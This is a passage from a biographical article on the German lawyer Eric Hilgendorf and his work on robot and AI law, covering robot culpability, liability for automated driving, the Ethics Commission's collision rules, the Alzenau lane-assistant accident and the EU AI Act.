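From 7 to 9 May 2012, Hilgendorf held a conference on robotics and legislation in Bielefeld, at the interdisciplinary centre that had hosted the work on human dignity. A news report published just before the conference, The Local's *Do robot lawyers dream of electric briefs?*, quotes his example of a care robot that mistakes a patient's breathing problems for snoring and doesn't call a doctor, and the patient then has a stroke. On the last day, Hanisch (2012), in *Haftungskonzepte für Roboter*, introduced liability law with a joke he credited to the writer Kurt Tucholsky, that a German who falls over looks around for someone to sue instead of getting up.

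The conference papers became the second volume of "Robotik und Recht", the series that Hilgendorf and Beck edit for the publisher Nomos. The series includes many doctoral theses as well as conference volumes, and had reached volume 20 by the centre's tenth anniversary in 2020. At the beginning of 2025 the centre changed its name to the Research Centre for AI and Robot Law, according to the University of Würzburg's *The research centre about itself*. Five years earlier, Beck and colleagues had already described AI as a central subject of its work.

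### Can a robot be guilty?

In 2012 Hilgendorf published "Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?" ("Can Robots Act Culpably?") in a volume that Beck edited. The essay is about whether words such as "act" and "guilt" can apply to robots.

"Act" is easier to apply to a machine than "guilt". Criminal lawyers usually define an act as conduct that a person's will controls, or at least could control, so someone who knocks over a lamp while asleep has not acted. A wheelchair has no will in the ordinary sense, but its program controls its movements, and lawyers could decide that this is enough. Guilt means that the offender can be blamed personally, because he could have obeyed the law and did not.

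Beck had discussed a similar problem in her JDZB lecture. She thought that a robot could have a legal duty only if it recognised a rule as binding and could put the rule before its own wishes. A machine that only weighs advantages against disadvantages might work badly, but it could not violate a duty. She still thought it quite likely that robots would one day meet these conditions, and that the German constitution would not prevent them from having duties.

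The philosopher Andreas Matthias had gone further. In a 2008 book he argued that machines which learn and act unsupervised create a "responsibility gap", because they cause harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. According to The Local, he proposed a criminal law for robots, arguing that they would eventually be responsible for themselves, like a teenager who leaves home.

Hilgendorf rejected Matthias's proposal before the Bielefeld conference. He said the subject was "not about tin comrades who develop consciousness" but about autonomous machines that needed insurance. He added, "We don't need new laws and no new criminal law." This doesn't really answer Matthias's argument, because the gap can exist even if no machine is ever conscious.

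A better answer is that some harm is nobody's fault, and that this is legally acceptable. In 2018 Hilgendorf took this view of a fatal accident involving a driver assistance system, which he described as a matter of fate. Matthias himself compares the problem to an earthquake that destroys a properly constructed building. But people may be less willing to accept harm as bad luck when a company has profited from the machine that caused it.

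Matthias had changed his mind about criminal law by the end of 2012. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that the requirements for criminal guilt are so high that we are unlikely to see a machine that meets them soon. He also pointed out that engineers can reliably prevent a particular error by reprogramming the machine, whereas five years in prison don't necessarily improve a person, which is a good reason to repair a robot rather than punish it.

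The remaining dispute was narrower and concerned compensation. Matthias wanted the law to treat the machine as liable, through a legal fiction like the one that makes a company liable, with its insurance paid for out of the value it produces. Hilgendorf had also considered compulsory insurance for autonomous machines, and he expected to see a machine held liable in a civil case within his lifetime. The two were therefore closer than the talk of "tin comrades" suggests. Compulsory insurance would also require a new law, although Hilgendorf had said none was needed.

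The idea of punishing nonhumans is much older than robots. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, recall that a court in Basel sentenced a rooster to death in 1474 for laying an egg that was supposed to hatch into a basilisk. They ask whether robots might one day seem no more "remote-controlled" than people, whose genes and upbringing also shape their decisions.

German lawyers are still arguing about the legal status of machines. In civil law, Verfassungsblog's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* argues for a limited legal status for software agents, against the prevailing view that the existing rules are enough. In criminal law, Spilgies (2026) reviews one monograph and lists six others from 2021 to 2025, noting that one of the six, by Nicolas Woltmann, discusses partial legal personality for social robots.

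### From leather spray to learning machines

Hilgendorf took a more practical approach in his 2013 essay on criminal product liability for semi-autonomous systems. He treated the robot simply as a product and considered what the people who make and sell it have to do. The essay appeared in a volume on criminal compliance, the measures companies take to keep their staff from committing offences. Gleß and Weigend cite it in their discussion of surgical robots.

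His law dissertation becomes useful here. In the leather spray case, the managers got into trouble for what they did after the complaints arrived. An autonomous machine can put its manufacturer in the same position. Gleß and Weigend give the example of an engineer who discovers only after several accidents that a driverless car misses right-of-way signs in certain light or weather. Nobody may be to blame for the first accident. But if the company knows about the fault and keeps quiet, prosecutors have a much easier case, because they can identify particular people who received the reports and failed to act.

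By the same reasoning, if the wheelchair had already swerved into three other cyclists, the manufacturer would have to warn its customers or recall it. The manufacturer might even find it easier to act than the makers of the spray did, because it can often update software remotely, whereas they could not change a can once they had sold it.

Accidents are harder to interpret when machines learn separately. Cans of the same spray have much the same contents, so an injury from one is a warning about the others. But if each wheelchair has learned from its own user, an accident with one may reveal little about the others, and the manufacturer first has to work out whether the cause is a fault in the product or something that one wheelchair learned.

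## What part has he played in making rules for automated driving and AI?

From 2014 Hilgendorf worked on these questions with people who could change the rules, first with carmakers and then as a member of a German commission, a European expert group and a Bavarian council. These bodies published their reports collectively, so his own articles are a better guide to his opinions.

### AdaptIVe and the missing driver

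AdaptIVe was a European project in which carmakers, suppliers and universities developed automated driving for car parks, towns and motorways. It ran for 42 months, until June 2017, and produced seven cars and a lorry to demonstrate the new functions. Innovations Report's *Who Should Be Legally Responsible for Autonomous Cars?*, a reprint of a Würzburg press release, puts the European Union's funding at about 16 million euros, including 230,000 for Hilgendorf's research centre.

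According to the press release, Hilgendorf led the project's legal research. But AdaptIVe's *Experts discuss legal aspects of automated driving* (2015), a report on a workshop in Paris, names Andreas Knapp of the carmaker Daimler as leader of the legal sub-project and lists Hilgendorf as a speaker. Knapp probably ran the sub-project, with Hilgendorf as its leading academic lawyer.

The lawyers' main obstacle was the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which required every vehicle to have a driver who could control it at all times. When the project began, Hilgendorf said the driver's control was no longer a suitable basis for rules on autonomous cars.

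AdaptIVe's *Final project results* (2017) explains that the group's eventual answer depended on how much the car does. At level 2 of the usual scale, the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road, and the lawyers saw no conflict with existing law. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. The lawyers thought this was probably compatible with the convention, because someone can still intervene. At level 4, the car drives itself in certain conditions. National laws did not yet allow this, but the lawyers suggested that whoever switches the system on might count as the driver.

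A United Nations regulation on steering was a less well-known obstacle. It allowed a car to correct its course briefly, but limited continuous automatic steering to 10 km/h, which is fast enough for parking but too slow for motorway driving.

The group also expected manufacturers to pay for accidents more often. A driver who may lawfully do other things is hard to blame, so an injured person will seek compensation from the manufacturer, who might then have to prove that the system did not cause the accident. In Germany, victims can also claim against the car's registered owner, who is liable without fault.

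The carmakers stood to benefit from the project's conclusion that the law should not hinder the technology. The forecast about liability was less welcome to them, which suggests the legal work was more than lobbying.

### The Ethics Commission

In September 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed Hilgendorf to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Its report of June 2017 contains 20 rules. One says that the state should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If they meet that condition, some unavoidable risk is not a reason to prohibit them.

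The report came too late to shape Germany's first law on automated driving, because parliament had already amended the Road Traffic Act that spring. The amendment let drivers hand over control to an automated system, provided they stayed alert enough to take it back. Hilgendorf wrote a commentary on that reform in 2017 and another on the draft of its successor in 2021. Kriebitz (2022) describes the commission's code, along with United Nations rules and laws in California, Nevada and Arizona, as an attempt to set common standards and win public trust.

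The rule that attracted most attention concerns accidents in which the car can only choose whom to hit. It prohibits choosing by personal features such as age or sex, or offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

### May a car count its victims?

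Suppose a car cannot stop in time and will kill three people if it stays on course, or one if it swerves. A German criminal lawyer's first answer is that nobody may kill the one to save the three, because each life has the highest value and three lives together are not worth more than one. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane.

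Hilgendorf had already written about this problem in February 2005, in a newspaper article on the classic cases of weighing life against life. Its title mentions an overloaded raft. His 2018 article in the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft*, a leading criminal law journal, discusses the ban on offsetting lives "in the age of digitisation".

Digitisation matters because the programmer decides long before the accident, without knowing who will be there. The commission used this to reconcile its two statements. If none of the four people in the example knows where they will stand, each has a three in four chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one in four chance if it swerves. Programming the car to swerve therefore lowers the risk equally for all four, and no one has yet picked out a victim.

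The word "equally" is the weak point in the argument, because cyclists mostly travel alone and bus passengers travel in groups, so a car that always spares the larger group would shift danger from bus passengers to cyclists. The argument also fails for a person on the pavement who would have been safe if the car had not swerved. The rule about people with no part in the risk seems to exclude that case, although it is unclear whether a pedestrian crossing the road has a part in it.

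The commission admitted that its members had not fully agreed on these questions and did not attribute any rule to an individual. Hilgendorf appears to hold that killing one innocent person to save several remains unlawful, but that causing fewer deaths is the lesser wrong and a programmer may aim for that. He thought that the commission had calmed the public debate and that the scholarly debate was only starting.

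Some of his colleagues were much stricter. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, cites Sander and Hollering, who think a fatal collision of this kind could well make someone guilty of murder or manslaughter. As with the leather spray managers, accepting a known danger can amount to intent, even for an engineer who wanted to save lives. Whoever programs a car to swerve into the smaller group foresees that somebody may die one day.

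Hilgendorf covered this disagreement in a book he edited in 2017, with essays by Valerius, Roßnagel and colleagues. Jan Joerden treats the car's algorithm as a problem of necessity, the defence that someone did harm to avert a greater one. Frank Schuster replies to him from the manufacturers' point of view, Susanne Beck looks at negligence, and Hilgendorf's own essay comes last.

Parliament dealt with part of the problem in 2021, when it allowed driverless cars in approved areas. Max Tauschhuber, a researcher at Hilgendorf's centre, explains the rules in Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*. If the car can't avoid all harm, it must put human life first. If lives are at stake either way, it must not rank people by personal characteristics. Tauschhuber adds that a car should not weigh a hundred lives against one either. But the statute's ban covers only personal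 characteristics, so Parliament left it unclear whether programmers may let a car take the number of people into account. The commission had been least sure about this question.

### The Aschaffenburg case

Real accidents rarely look like that example. The accident Hilgendorf discusses most happened in 2012 in Alzenau, near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. A driver had a stroke at the entrance to the town and lost consciousness with his hands still on the wheel. The car drifted to the right and would probably have come to rest in some bushes, but its lane-keeping assistant steered it back onto the road.

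In *Offene Fragen im Kontext von automatisiertem Fahren und AI*, Geisberger (2020) quotes Hilgendorf's account of what followed. The car went on for another 1.5 kilometres and hit a family in the town. The mother and child died at the scene, and the father was hurt but survived. The University of Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* identifies the child as the mother's son.

The driver was not to blame, since he could not have foreseen the stroke. The assistant had clearly contributed to the deaths, because without it the car would have left the road. So the case depended on whether the people who had designed and sold the assistant had failed to take the required care.

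The public prosecutor closed the investigation, reasoning that a safety system need not exhaust "every technical possibility". He based this on social adequacy, the idea that criminal law does not cover conduct within the normal bounds of social life.

Hilgendorf reaches a similar result through the doctrine of permitted risk, in articles on this case and on the doctrine itself, also from 2018. "Accidents are unavoidable," he said in carhs' *Autos verklagen* (2018), a piece in an automotive trade magazine. He argues that anyone who wants a technology has to accept some danger from it, and that nobody would build life-saving driver assistance systems if every fatal accident made an engineer a criminal.

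The doctrine still requires care, which for Hilgendorf means that the manufacturer must have done everything that could reasonably be expected to make the product safe. Suppose a lane-keeping assistant saves a hundred lives for every death it causes. If a cheap sensor could have detected that the driver had stopped responding, the manufacturer can't defend that death by pointing to the hundred lives saved.

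He applies the same standard to cars already on the road. As in the leather spray case, what the manufacturer knows then matters. In 2012 a manufacturer might have said that it had not thought of an unconscious driver who keeps hold of the wheel, but it could not say this after the accident became known.

### Who decides which risks are permitted?

Eva Geisberger raised the best objection to Hilgendorf's approach in a talk in Würzburg in January 2020. She asked why the assistant could take a car into a town without braking, and whether it should have switched itself off there. She also asked what safety analyses and tests the developers had done, and what criteria the authorities had used to approve the system. Without answers, a prosecutor can hardly judge whether the manufacturer did what could reasonably be expected.

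Geisberger's wider complaint is that industry sets much of the standard itself. She quotes a 2019 paper by Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and other companies, who argue that society has long accepted a residual risk from airbags and new medicines. She calls such comparisons absurd, because nobody can extrapolate statistically from known dangers to unknown ones. Medicines also differ in that a patient agrees to take them and hopes to benefit, whereas the family in Alzenau had not chosen the lane-keeping assistant.

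Hilgendorf can answer that courts, not companies, ultimately decide what is reasonable, and that pedestrians also benefit if cars leave their lanes less often. This is a fair defence of the doctrine but a weaker one of the decision in this case, because no trial court examines the design when a prosecutor closes an investigation. He has described the most pressing practical task as limiting manufacturers' criminal liability in a transparent and verifiable way. Scholars are still working on it. *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge und strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* (2025), a thesis in the same series as Hilgendorf's law dissertation, uses permitted risk to determine when an automated vehicle is defective if no specific rule settles the matter.

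### From European guidelines to the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission chose Hilgendorf as one of 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Under the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability.

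The guidelines were not binding, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, immediately criticized them. He complained that the group had watered down its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and spoke of ethics washing. Still, the guidelines had some effect on the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose preamble refers to them and repeats the seven principles. The Act itself bans several practices outright.

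A second paper by the group shows why its texts are poor evidence of Hilgendorf's views. In June 2019 the experts urged lawmakers not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. Hilgendorf expects to see a machine held liable in a civil case, which readers would not guess from the paper. The two positions are compatible because his is only a prediction.

His Bavarian posts were less closely connected to legislation. From 2019 to 2024 he was one of the directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation in Munich, where scholars from several disciplines study how computers change society. Since 2020 he has been a member of the Bavarian AI Council, which advises the state government. The clearest evidence of his role is a workshop on the planned AI Act, held in Würzburg in April 2022. The University of Würzburg's *News of the Robotics Law Research Centre* lists the council,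 the institute and Hilgendorf's centre among the organisers.

### Writing on the AI Act and generative AI

Hilgendorf and the public lawyer David Roth-Isigkeit published a handbook on the draft AI Act in 2023, a year before the EU adopted it. Hilgendorf wrote the opening chapter, on the Act's origins and guiding values. By January 2025 the University of Würzburg had announced a second edition in its list of his publications. A commentary on the Act followed in 2025.

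The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For most other software, it requires only openness about its use or nothing at all. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. It mainly regulates products and companies and is enforced through fines, so it does not define when a person is guilty of a crime.

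Hilgendorf's 2024 essays deal with that remaining area. One, in the *JuristenZeitung*, covers virtual worlds, generative AI and criminal law. The Federal Ministry of Justice hosted a symposium on the same subjects on 6 May 2024, and the University of Würzburg lists it among his chair's events. Defamation is one example of the difficulty. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a real person, the software cannot commit an offence, and its developers don't know about the claim. A user who passes it on may be liable, but many users will believe it.

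Another essay is about "paper mills", businesses that sell fabricated research articles, which AI has made much cheaper to produce. A scientist who uses such an article to win a grant may be committing fraud against the funder. A scientist who uses one only to impress colleagues also deceives them, but this isn't fraud, because fraud requires a financial loss and the colleagues lose no money.

He had been interested in AI in the courts for some time. In 2019 he published an essay on evidence from "intelligent" machines, taking its title from the officer's claim in Kafka's *In the Penal Colony* that guilt is never in doubt. His chair listed a workshop on AI in the judiciary with the Higher Regional Court in Bamberg for April 2023. In 2024 he wrote about the "high dignity of the office of judge" in the age of AI for a volume in honour of the Israeli judge Yoram Danziger.

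The AI Act treats software that helps judges to research and interpret facts or law as high-risk, so its makers must document it and allow for human oversight. A judge could still sign whatever the software proposes without checking it. In 2024, Hilgendorf published a commentary on the German offence of perverting the course of justice, which applies to judges who deliberately misapply the law. A judge who carelessly copies an invented precedent from a chatbot would probably not be guilty, because the offence requires intent, and the losing party would have to appeal.
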